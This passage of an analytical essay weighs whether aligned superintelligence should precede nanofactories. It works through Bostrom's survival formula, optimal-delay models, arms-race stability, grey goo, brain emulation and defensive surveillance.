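Let *q* be the chance that someone eventually builds superintelligence in a world that already has nanofactories. The chance of survival with nanotechnology first is then (1 − *n*)(1 − *q* × *a′*). If the AI risk is 30 percent in either order and the nanotechnology risk is 10 percent, AI first gives better odds of survival only if *q* is above about 74 percent. Someone who sees a one in three chance of a permanent ban should therefore prefer nanotechnology first, if survival is all that matters. Bostrom would object that other things matter too, because a permanent ban would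 give up the end of disease and poverty that he hopes for.

A permanent ban on superintelligence seems unlikely in a world where nanotechnology came first. Bostrom pointed out in 2026 that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. A nanofactory would also make any ban much harder to enforce. Governments can now watch the few companies that make advanced chips, but they could not easily watch everyone who owned a machine able to make computers. Bostrom's premise is therefore strongest if nanotechnology has already arrived, which is the case his argument depends on.

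### Aligned with whom?

The formula counts a misaligned superintelligence as a catastrophe and any other outcome as success. But an AI that doesn't destroy humanity may still fail to protect it from nanotechnology. Human-level AI might arrive decades before a superintelligence and offer little protection in the meantime. For this argument, "AI first" has to mean that a powerful, aligned system is in place before the first nanofactory, which is a stricter condition than human-level AI arriving first.

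An aligned system might also lack the authority to act. Protecting the world from nanotechnology could require inspecting laboratories in countries that do not trust the system or its owners. Those governments might refuse, and an AI that respected their wishes would have to accept that.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, a 40 percent chance of a protective superintelligence, and a 30 percent chance of AI that does no great harm but leaves people to deal with nanotechnology alone. With a 10 percent nanotechnology risk, the chance of survival with AI first is 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.90, or 67 percent. The chance with nanotechnology first is 63 percent, so the advantage of AI first has shrunk from seven percentage points to four.

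Bostrom recognised in 2003 that the makers of a superintelligence might design it to serve only themselves. Such a system would be aligned with its makers. It might prevent terrorists from using nanotechnology while helping its makers use it against everyone else. The formula would count this as a success if humanity survived, even though most people would die.

### State risk and step risk

Bostrom returned to the order of arrival in chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguished state risk, which grows with the time spent in a condition, from step risk, which people face once, when they go through a transition. The risk of an asteroid strike is a state risk, and each extra century adds to it. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, because running twice as fast does not halve the danger. He argued that superintelligence would virtually eliminate natural risks such as asteroids,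 supervolcanoes and pandemics, and would reduce many human-made risks.

The risk from superintelligence is mainly a step risk. The risk from nanotechnology is partly a step risk too, since governments might fight over who gets the first nanofactory. But much of it would be a state risk, which grows with each year that people could use nanofactories as weapons. The nanotechnology risk in the formula therefore depends on how long people have to wait for an AI that can help.

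If nanofactories carried a 2 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 6 percent over a three-year wait for aligned AI and about 45 percent over a thirty-year wait. If AI carried a 30 percent risk when it came first, having nanotechnology arrive three years before it could still be safer if that reduced the AI risk to below 26 percent. With a thirty-year gap, even eliminating the AI risk would not be enough. A shorter gap limits the danger from nanotechnology but gives researchers less time to make AI safer.

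State risk also matters before either technology exists. If the present world is very dangerous, people should want superintelligence soon to make it safer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, Bostrom judged the state risk of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI itself. He therefore thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad, since it would bring AI sooner.

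The guide includes an objection by Kenzi Amodei, who concluded that dangers other than AI, especially those we might meet before it, deserve more weight than Bostrom gave them. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but see no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space. There must be at least one step between the formation of a star and such a civilisation that almost nobody gets past, called the Great Filter. If that step is still ahead of us, something usually stops civilisations at about our stage. A superintelligence that takes over and spreads through space is probably not the cause, because we would see that too.

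Nanotechnology would fit this description if it destroyed its makers but did not spread beyond their planet. One reader replied that an AI could also destroy a civilisation without leaving its planet. Another thought the known risks were not nearly deadly enough to explain an empty sky, which makes it more likely that the improbable step is behind us, perhaps in the origin of life. The objection is a reason to be less confident that the present is safe, but it is too speculative a basis for deciding how quickly to build AI.

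### Does the argument favour speed?

In 2014 Bostrom still preferred that superintelligence come before nanotechnology and other dangerous technologies, but he argued that if natural risks are small, it may not matter much whether this happens early or late. He added that arguments for hurrying work only if superintelligence is equally risky whenever people build it. He expected the risk to fall over several decades as researchers learned how to control such systems.

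*TheCentralArgument Map*, a diagram of the book's reasoning, includes the counterargument that society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only once developers are trying to build it, so an early start gives people more time to get ready. Whatever its merits in 2014, this argument gives little reason to speed up now, since several of the world's richest companies have already started.

How long to delay advanced AI depends on how fast the AI risk falls and how dangerous the wait is. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites Binder's simple 2021 model of this choice. If the aim is to maximize humanity's chance of survival, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of surviving AI by a larger proportion than the year's other dangers take away. Suppose the AI risk starts at 30 percent and the other dangers amount to 1 percent a year. If a year of safety research cuts the AI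 risk to 27 percent, the chance of surviving AI rises from 70 to 73 percent, a relative gain of about 4 percent, which exceeds the 1 percent lost to other dangers.

At present, delaying AI adds very little risk from nanotechnology. The higher of the earlier estimates gave a 4 percent chance that a nanofactory would be built by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first, or about 0.3 percent a year. If a nanofactory built without AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, each year of delay adds about a 0.03 percent chance of a nanotechnology catastrophe. Safety research during that year would offset this if it lowered the AI risk from 30 to 29.98 percent. The table shows the best length of delay when the AI risk starts at 30 percent and falls by a constant proportion each year.

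| Danger from everything except AI, per year | Best delay if AI risk falls by 10% a year | Best delay if AI risk falls by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (nanotechnology alone) | 44 years | 150 years |
| 0.1% | 33 years | 92 years |
| 1% | 12 years | none |
| 5% | none | none |

The longest delays should not be taken literally. No research field improves at a constant rate for a century, and the chance of a nanofactory would not stay the same that long either. Waiting would also become more dangerous if AI that was not yet superintelligent could help somebody build one. But the table still shows that the danger from nanotechnology gives little reason to hurry unless a nanofactory is close or safety research has stopped making progress.

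Bostrom's 2026 paper may look like a return to his original advice. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He summarises his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then be prepared to pause before deploying it fully. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best pause lasts months or a few years.

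He reaches this view by asking a different question, namely what would best serve the interests of people alive today alone. Most of them would gain from a technology that cured ageing, and about 170,000 of them die every day. In his simplest model, successful superintelligence would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, so launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent.

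A slightly fuller version of the model allows for safety research. If *p* is the initial AI risk, *s* the continuous rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after success, the best delay is

(1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the AI risk starts at 30 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about four and a half years, and the risk at launch would still be about 19 percent. Someone who wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and put the other dangers at 0.1 percent a year, would wait 33 years, until the AI risk was below 1 percent. The waits differ because an average person in the model has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, while humanity as a whole faces a much smaller chance of extinction.

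In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treated Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection has force against anyone who uses the paper as a complete guide to policy, but Bostrom did not offer it as one. In a note at the head of the forum version, he wrote that he had planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but had left this for future work that might never get done. In the discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not claim to endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered.

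Bostrom has therefore revised his advice about speed. In 2003 he thought that building superintelligence as soon as possible would minimise the overall risk, but by 2014 he thought an earlier arrival was probably more dangerous. His 2026 paper favours speed for the sake of people now alive and leaves open the question about humanity's survival. He made these changes without withdrawing his preference for superintelligence before nanotechnology. The 2026 paper treats other powerful technologies as part of a background danger that he expects to grow.

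### When both arrive together

In the argument so far, the two technologies arrive separately, with enough time after the first to prepare for the second. If AI leads to a nanofactory within months or a few years, people may have to deal with both at once, even though AI came first.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence is available to solve them. They therefore reject the common view that everything depends on alignment, in which people either fail to align AI and lose control for good, or succeed and use it to solve their other problems. They think atomically precise manufacturing could make drone swarms, non-biological viruses and "mirrored" bacteria, against which our immune systems would have little defence.

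"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" describes what would have happened if the technological and political changes of the past century had been squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI could speed up the invention of weapons without helping people agree any faster on how to control them.

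MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe how a defensive technology could start a war. If a country expects its rival to have an effective missile defence soon, it may attack before the defence is ready. A nanofactory could put rivals under the same pressure to attack early, even before it had made any weapons, because a factory that can copy itself in hours could give its owner an overwhelming lead within days.

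Now *p* stands for the chance that an aligned AI has its protection in place before anyone misuses a nanofactory. The AI risk is still 30 percent, and the baseline for each result is the 63 percent chance of survival when nanotechnology comes first and does nothing to reduce the AI risk.

| Chance that protection arrives in time (*p*) | Survival if unprotected nanotechnology risk is 10% | Survival if haste raises it to 30% |
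|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% | 68% |
| 50% | 67% | 60% |
| 10% | 64% | 51% |

The alternative to AI coming first is a slower future in which human institutions have years to adapt to nanofactories before they have to deal with AI. If nanotechnology is no more dangerous when it arrives rapidly, AI coming first is slightly safer than that alternative, even with unreliable protection. If rapid arrival triples the danger, AI coming first is safer only when protection has more than a two in three chance of arriving in time.

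There are reasons to expect defences to be ready in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will speed up research least in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, and developing a nanofactory would take many of them. AI could work on defences in the meantime. But some defences would also be slow to put in place. Even if an AI designed a detector in an afternoon, governments would still have to agree to install it and let foreign inspectors check it.

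If AI comes first, the time left to prepare for nanotechnology could be short or long. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* offers one writer's guesses about the time between AGI and an AI that could produce a century of technological progress in one year, given control of laboratories and factories. It gives a 25 percent chance that this takes less than two years, a 50 percent chance of less than ten, and a 75 percent chance of less than fifty. The 2022 review's median date for a nanofactory was 2110, which is less than a century away, so such an AI might build one in about a year if the chemistry allows it. On these figures, there is about a one in four chance that AI could build a nanofactory within roughly three years of AGI, and a similar chance that people would have half a century or more to prepare.

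An AI that could build a nanofactory in a year could presumably design defences in the same year. The danger would depend heavily on how many groups had such an AI. If one group was well ahead, it could keep the nanofactory to itself until the defences were ready, though everyone else would have to trust it with enormous power. If several rivals were months apart, each would have a reason to build its own nanofactory before the defences existed.

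In a 2026 paper, Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers first have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown. He warns that this could be a dangerous time to wait, since systems close to AGI might already be spreading biological weapons or drone swarms, or pushing governments towards war. A group far enough ahead could use such a pause to test its AI before asking it to design a nanofactory. This would delay the nanofactory along with the AI, unless a rival was working on both.

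## Is there a case for letting nanotechnology come first?

There is a case for letting nanotechnology come first, but it depends on a long period in which people have nanofactories but not advanced AI. People might use that time to copy or improve human minds, build better defences and learn how to align AI. They would also have to avoid wars fought with weapons that nanofactories could produce in enormous numbers within days. Computers made in the factories would soon make AI easier to build. The case would also be hard to act on, because AI is so far ahead.

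### Nanofactories in human hands

Such a world might arise if AI research stalled or governments banned it while laboratories kept working towards a nanofactory. People would still design products, run companies and command armies. Making things would be cheap, and a machine the size of a desktop appliance could do it almost anywhere.

Gubrud expected this to upset the world economy. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he predicted that countries would make most goods at home from local materials, so trade would shrink and countries would lose one of their strongest reasons to keep the peace. He also thought wage labour would disappear, but that seems less likely without AI, because most workers in rich countries provide services that no factory can replace. Countries that depend on exporting raw materials or cheap manufactured goods would suffer more than rich ones.

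The same machines could make weapons. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about centrifuges for enriching uranium and new kinds of drones. Inspectors can now look for large industrial plants and purchases of specialised parts, but the owner of a nanofactory could make the parts on site, test a new design the same day, and build more nanofactories. Governments could still control uranium ore, because a nanofactory could not turn carbon into uranium, but many other weapons don't require such rare materials.

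Phoenix suggested to Open Philanthropy's staff that the technology might start an arms race, or that one country might use force to stop another from getting it. A terrorist group might also mass-produce weapons without any government's help. To prevent unauthorised use, Drexler proposes designing nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. This would work only as long as every owner had a restricted machine. A single unrestricted factory could make more like it, and a government that wanted weapons would keep some for itself.

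### Why rivals might attack first

Gubrud mainly argued that well-matched countries with nanotechnology could not keep a stable peace. He thought the technology would fail two tests from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if a country can gain a large advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a country can gain one by attacking first. Nuclear weapons eventually passed both tests fairly well, because neither superpower could escape retaliation however many bombs it built.

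The arms race would be unstable because the factories copy themselves. Gubrud supposed that mature assemblers might double in number every fifteen minutes, so a country that started one generation late would have half as many weapons as its rival. He thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack. The table shows how long a head start one side would need to gain a ten-to-one lead, if both began with the same machinery and neither ran short of materials or power.

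| Time for production to double | Head start that gives a ten-to-one lead |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes (Gubrud's mature assemblers) | 50 minutes |
| 10,000 seconds (Drexler's projection) | 9 hours |
| 3 days (the standard for consequential APM) | 10 days |
| 1 year (Binder's estimate for ordinary automated industry) | 3 years and 4 months |

A government that discovers a rival's build-up has time to negotiate if the danger is three years away. It has very little time if the danger is ten days away, and with 50 minutes it could do almost nothing except start its own factories. Gubrud expected the first systems to be slower than the mature ones he described. He also thought the race would slow once each side had used up its available materials and energy, though he believed that could happen within hours.

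A crisis would be unstable because no border divides the open ocean or the space near the Earth, so opposing countries' small weapons would be mixed together there. An attacker could order all its weapons to strike at the same instant. The victim's warning could travel no faster than light, and as the weapons multiplied, the distance between opponents would shrink, leaving even less time to respond. Missile submarines now make retaliation likely because they are hard to find, but they could not hide in a sea full of tiny sensors.

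Nuclear weapons might therefore stop deterring attacks. A country with nanofactories could dig deep shelters for its whole population and build large numbers of interceptors, or send insect-sized devices to disable its rival's missiles. Gubrud also considered that a country that had fallen behind might protect itself by making more bombs, and he could easily imagine nanotechnology producing warheads by the million.

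Umbrello and Baum thought such fears might be overstated. By their count, only ten of about 200 countries had ever built nuclear weapons, and only two of those had run an open-ended arms race. They added that most countries now prefer accurate weapons that do less damage. If nanofactories made those weapons cheap, nuclear powers might find it easier to give up their bombs.

The history they cite is about weapons that take years to build, which gave countries time to see what their rivals were doing. That history is reassuring if a nanofactory takes months to double its output, but much less so if it takes hours, because a country that waits for proof of a build-up may already have lost. The two views therefore differ partly over how fast the machinery would be, and nobody has measurements that would settle this.

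### Could the first owner dominate?

If one country could win outright, the arms race might be short. In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky debated a general version of this question, mainly whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools useful for improving one another, and it keeps the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what evidence would persuade an investor that the plan could work.

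Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it never came close to dominating anything and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a big community of builders and users.

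Yudkowsky replied that an innovation much larger than farming should have at least as large an effect as farming had. The two then listed conditions that affect how far a winner can get ahead. Information leaks help rivals catch up, as does any need to buy from other firms. Early success is worth more if it helps a competitor succeed again or lets it seize something that others can't take back. Yudkowsky added how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this speed and the accumulated advantage from earlier success explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not.

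A nanofactory would score extremely high on Yudkowsky's measure, since its output can be another nanofactory. It could also supply many of its own parts, so its owner would depend less on other firms. But copying a nanofactory does not improve it. Without advanced AI, people would still have to design new weapons, medicines and computers, and Hanson's point about small insights applies to that work. A nanofactory's designs would be data files, so a spy who stole the right ones could give a rival the whole technology.

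The first owner could therefore gain an overwhelming lead in quantity before anyone else had a factory, but would find it harder to keep a lead in quality. Gubrud doubted that any country would get that far ahead. He expected a race to begin once assemblers seemed about five years away, and thought the winner would lead by at most a few years. That is still a very long time for machinery that doubles in days. To stop the leader from using its advantage, Gubrud relied on nuclear deterrence and the reluctance of democratic politicians to start a war. Neither safeguard is secure, and rivals who feared such a lead would have reason to race even if nobody ever achieved one.

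### Why grey goo ranks lower

*Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reported on a paper by Drexler and Phoenix about runaway replicators. A runaway replicator would have to be tiny and mobile, carry complete instructions for copying itself, and contain all the equipment needed to turn living matter into parts, while a fixed nanofactory needs none of these features.

Phoenix therefore thought that grey goo could result only from a deliberate and difficult engineering project. He and Drexler considered large numbers of non-replicating weapons a more serious danger, because they would be easier to make and many more people would want them. Governments and armies have much more use for drones than for a weapon that would also consume its makers.

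Both men were promoting nanotechnology and had an interest in calming the public. But Jones and Marblestone, who expected progress to be slower, also told Open Philanthropy that grey goo was a distant and perhaps unlikely possibility. Umbrello and Baum gave grey goo little weight because few people want to destroy all life on Earth, and those few would probably lack the skill.

This is a good argument about the early years of nanotechnology. It weakens as the tools spread and improve, because one success would be enough, and Phoenix himself thought someone would probably try eventually.

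Whether AI should come first depends partly on which danger from nanotechnology is more serious. According to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a few prominent transhumanists wanted aligned AI as soon as possible to prevent grey goo. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015, and put the chance of human extinction at 70 percent or more. If grey goo is difficult to make and would come late, people would have longer to prepare for it and little reason to hurry AI because of it. War between countries with nanofactories is a better reason to want help from AI.

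### Copying human minds first

Gubrud gave one of the bleakest accounts of nanotechnology, but also a reason to want it early. He thought the worst case for an arms race would be if assemblers arrived with or after advanced AI, because AI could rush them from the laboratory to full-scale use. If assemblers came early, people would have a better chance to get used to factories that copy themselves. His argument is about controlling nanotechnology, and it would apply even if AI were perfectly aligned.

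Eth gave a different reason, that nanotechnology might lead to a safer kind of AI. He hoped that nanoscale probes would make whole brain emulation possible before anyone built human-level AI from scratch or by borrowing principles from the brain. An emulation of a decent person should begin with that person's values, so its makers would not have to specify fairness or happiness in a program. Psychologists could test it for antisocial tendencies. Small errors in the copy might do little harm, since brains tolerate small disturbances.

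Eth also expected emulations to be easier to stop if something went wrong. The first one would be about as capable as a person, and none of the billions of people alive has taken over the world. It would probably also improve itself slowly, because the brain's design is messy and hard to modify.

Bostrom objected that emulation would only postpone the main danger. AI built from scratch could eventually become more powerful than any emulation, so people would still have to survive its arrival. Eth accepted this, but thought emulations could manage that transition better than ordinary people. Their makers could choose clever and ethical people to copy. The copies could also think perhaps 1,000 times faster, according to an estimate by Hanson that Eth cites. At that speed, a team could do ten years of alignment research in less than four days.

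But the speed would help careless developers just as much. If one group of emulations could study safety for ten years in four days, another could spend those four days building a dangerous AI, and people outside would have almost no time to intervene. Eth acknowledged that competition might be fierce in a world of emulations, and that employers might copy the most profitable workers rather than the most ethical ones. He thought the emulations would still tend to be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today.

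The probes would also help people build brain-inspired AI, which Eth considered the most dangerous kind because it would be hard to align and would lack an emulation's human values. He still expected the probes to lower the risk, because he assumed that without them emulation and brain-inspired AI would arrive close together, with AI built from scratch arriving much earlier or later. In that case, a few years' help could easily put emulation ahead of brain-inspired AI, but would be less likely to put brain-inspired AI ahead of AI built from scratch. This argument is reasonable if the arrival dates are spaced that way, but he offered little evidence that they are.

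Probes might also raise living people's intelligence or connect their brains more closely to computers. Eth hoped this would make mistakes in aligning AI less likely. Medical trials of implants that raise intelligence would probably take many years, and the people who benefited might choose to work on making AI more powerful.

### Weighing the other benefits

Umbrello and Baum tried to judge atomically precise manufacturing by adding up its effects in six sectors, with a seventh term for anything they had missed, but they did not quantify any of the terms.

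| Sector | Their judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Modest benefit | Extra goods help less when people are already well off |
| Environment | Very large benefit | Cheap solar panels, and machines to take carbon dioxide out of the air |
| Military affairs | Tentatively a benefit | It could replace nuclear weapons, but could also arm terrorists |
| Other surveillance | Unclear | It could catch criminals or strengthen a dictatorship |
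| AI | Harm, possibly large | Faster computers would leave less time to correct an AI |
| Space travel | Large benefit, but not urgent | Spacecraft would be lighter, stronger and cheaper |

They found some reason to expect a net benefit, mainly because climate change is a large, well-established danger, while the risk from AI was more speculative. They added that the answer could easily change if the danger from AI or terrorists turned out to be large.

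Since 2018, solar panels have become very cheap without nanofactories, so part of the largest benefit is arriving anyway, and advanced AI looks much closer than it did. The total also depends on what one counts. Someone who cares mostly about extinction should give much more weight to the AI row than to the environmental one, because a misaligned superintelligence might end humanity, while climate change could do enormous harm without doing so.

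Umbrello and Baum also criticised Bostrom's preference for AI first, saying that it assumes nanotechnology would be harmful on balance without AI to guide it. His argument doesn't require that assumption, because a technology can do more good than harm and still carry a risk of catastrophe that would be smaller if an aligned AI arrived first.

Bostrom's argument would fail if nanotechnology prevented more catastrophes than it caused, for example by ending the danger of nuclear war. The nanotechnology risk in the survival formula would then be negative, and people would be safer facing AI after nanotechnology even if AI itself had become no safer. This is possible, but countries would have to replace their nuclear weapons with cheap precision weapons without fighting over the change.

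Abundance might not make countries less likely to fight, either. They would have less reason to fight over food, houses and energy if everyone could make these cheaply, but Gubrud expected them to compete for places that nanotechnology had made newly useful, such as the deep ocean, Antarctica and space. He wanted countries to agree on how to divide these places before anyone could exploit them, since agreeing would be harder afterwards.

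### Watching and defending

People with nanofactories might protect themselves with better sensors, and so have less need for a superintelligence. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann propose a version of this in which no single authority has control. They think even an aligned superintelligence in charge of the world would be at best a benevolent dictator, and that people should look for arrangements in which many parties check one another.

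They compare three ways to watch for hidden weapons programmes. A government could watch everyone, which invites abuse. Everyone could watch everyone else, including the government, which would limit abuse but destroy privacy. Or an automatic network could collect information and reveal it to people only when it met conditions they had agreed in advance.

The US National Security Agency once built something close to the last of these. Its ThinThread system encrypted data about individuals until a judge found good reason to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a system that lacked those protections. The episode suggests that such a network may be technically feasible, but that frightened institutions may drop its safeguards.

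A defensive network would also have to stop the attacks it detected. Peterson and colleagues take up Drexler's idea of an "active shield", a network of machines that does both. Engineers could design and simulate the shield before anyone could build it. Countries could then inspect the design openly and switch the shield on together.

The designs would create their own danger, because anyone who knew how to build the shield would also know that the first country able to build it could attack the others before they were protected. A country that wants peace may then strike first because it fears that its rival will. Peterson and colleagues write that they see "no simple answer" to this problem.

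The shield would also need software that an enemy could not break into. They point out that engineers have known most of the methods for building it since the 1960s and 1970s, but few companies use them, because everyone would have to replace systems they already depend on. This is strong evidence against assuming that people will adopt a defence just because it exists.

Better sensors might help governments find dangerous AI projects too, and Umbrello and Baum count this as a possible benefit of nanotechnology coming first. But a nanofactory would make these projects harder to find. A large AI training run now needs a data centre that uses as much power as a town. If Drexler's projections are right, a nanocomputer drawing ten kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car, could do the computing for Grok 4's training in 58 days. Inspectors would have to search houses and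 garages instead of a few hundred industrial sites.

### How long would the AI-free years last?

Any benefit of facing advanced AI later requires a gap between the first nanofactory and the first advanced AI. How long that gap lasts depends on why advanced AI doesn't yet exist when the nanofactory is built.

| Why there is no advanced AI yet | What nanocomputers would do | Likely length of the gap |
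|---|---|---|
| Developers lack computing power or electricity | Remove the obstacle | Short, perhaps a few years or less |
| Governments have banned it | Make secret projects cheaper and smaller | As long as the ban holds |
| Nobody has found some essential idea | Speed up the search, perhaps only a little | Possibly decades |

A shortage of computing power would give the worst result, because the dangers of AI would follow those of nanofactories almost at once. A ban could last longer if governments trusted one another, but the arms race Gubrud describes would give each a reason to cheat. Anyone with an AI that could design weapons would no longer have to wait for human engineers.

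The case for letting nanotechnology come first is therefore strongest if AI still lacks some essential idea. But alignment would then be harder to study, because researchers would not know what kind of system they had to align. They could still study existing language models, and nanocomputers would let them run much larger experiments. How well the results applied to the eventual system would depend on how closely it resembled those models.

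Developing emulations, negotiating new treaties and doing much alignment research would take more than three years. A gap of thirty years between nanotechnology and advanced AI would leave time for all of these, but it would also mean thirty years of the arms race Gubrud describes. The case for letting nanotechnology come first works only if countries learn to control nanofactories quickly and then keep the peace for a long time.

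### Could anyone choose the order?

Bostrom's term "differential technological development" means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. It is based on the view that people can rarely stop a useful technology permanently but can often influence when it arrives.

Yudkowsky pointed out in his 2008 chapter that a few people can speed up a technology by funding a laboratory or solving a hard problem. But slowing it down requires most of the people working on it to cooperate, because any who refuse can carry on.

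Eth also recommended speeding up safeguards rather than slowing risky work. Far fewer people work on safeguards than on the risky work, so an extra person makes a bigger difference there. Companies with money at stake will resist a slowdown, and calls for one may lead researchers to dismiss every safety warning as alarmism. If only cautious developers stop, they will leave the work to careless ones.

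In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, nevertheless asked for slower development of frontier AI, to gain an extra year or two for making it safer. A delay of that length also gives an idea of how much a slowdown might change which technology comes first. The table compares it with the 2022 review's median date for a nanofactory, which was 2110 if the technology is possible at all. The last two columns show how many times faster than forecast nanotechnology would have to advance from 2026 to arrive at the same time as AI.

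| AI arrives without a slowdown | Gap until 2110 | Speed-up needed | Speed-up needed if AI is two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 80 years | 21 times | 14 times |
| 2035 | 75 years | 9 times | 8 times |
| 2047 | 63 years | 4 times | 3.7 times |

Two extra years would close only about 3 percent of any of these gaps. The 2110 date is a very rough guess, and the recent Canadian experiments are a reason to move it earlier. But even if a nanofactory were due in 2060, an AI that arrived in 2035 would be 25 years ahead. Only a slowdown in AI lasting decades could reverse the order by itself, so a pause of a year or two is no reason to plan for nanotechnology to come first.

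The remaining option is to speed up nanotechnology, which a small group could attempt because the field is so small. The 2022 review advised against this for three reasons. The effects could be dramatic, and nobody knows whether they would be good or bad. Faster progress could be hard to reverse, since visible success attracts more researchers and money. Waiting would let people learn more before they decide. The review also expressed concern about publicity that might start a rush, especially talk about military uses, which could steer the field towards weapons.

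These reasons seem sound. Waiting does little harm while a nanofactory is probably decades away. If someone sped up nanotechnology but AI still came first, people would not gain the time to adapt that Gubrud hoped for. They would also have less time after AI arrived to prepare for nanofactories, and might have to deal with both technologies at once.

People can pursue many of the supposed benefits of developing nanotechnology before advanced AI without building a nanofactory. Neuroscientists can develop finer probes, engineers can build better sensors and secure software, and diplomats can negotiate over space and the deep sea. Most of this work would be useful whichever technology came first. The probes are the main exception, because they might help researchers develop brain-inspired AI.

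The 2022 review recommended watching for signs that nanotechnology was speeding up. It expected many years of visible work before anyone built a nanofactory, with companies and universities involved much as they are in AI today. If leading scientists in the field suddenly stopped publishing, that might reveal a secret programme. The review suggested having two or three people spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years. It also proposed an exercise: suppose the technology will arrive in 2032, and work out what to do about it.

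According to the review, the most likely surprises were unexpectedly easy progress with scanning probe microscopes and help from AI that was not yet transformative. Both have become more plausible since 2022. The Canadian team has shown that these microscopes can build small carbon structures, and AI has become much better at molecular design. Neither development means a nanofactory is close, but together they strengthen the case for monitoring the field.
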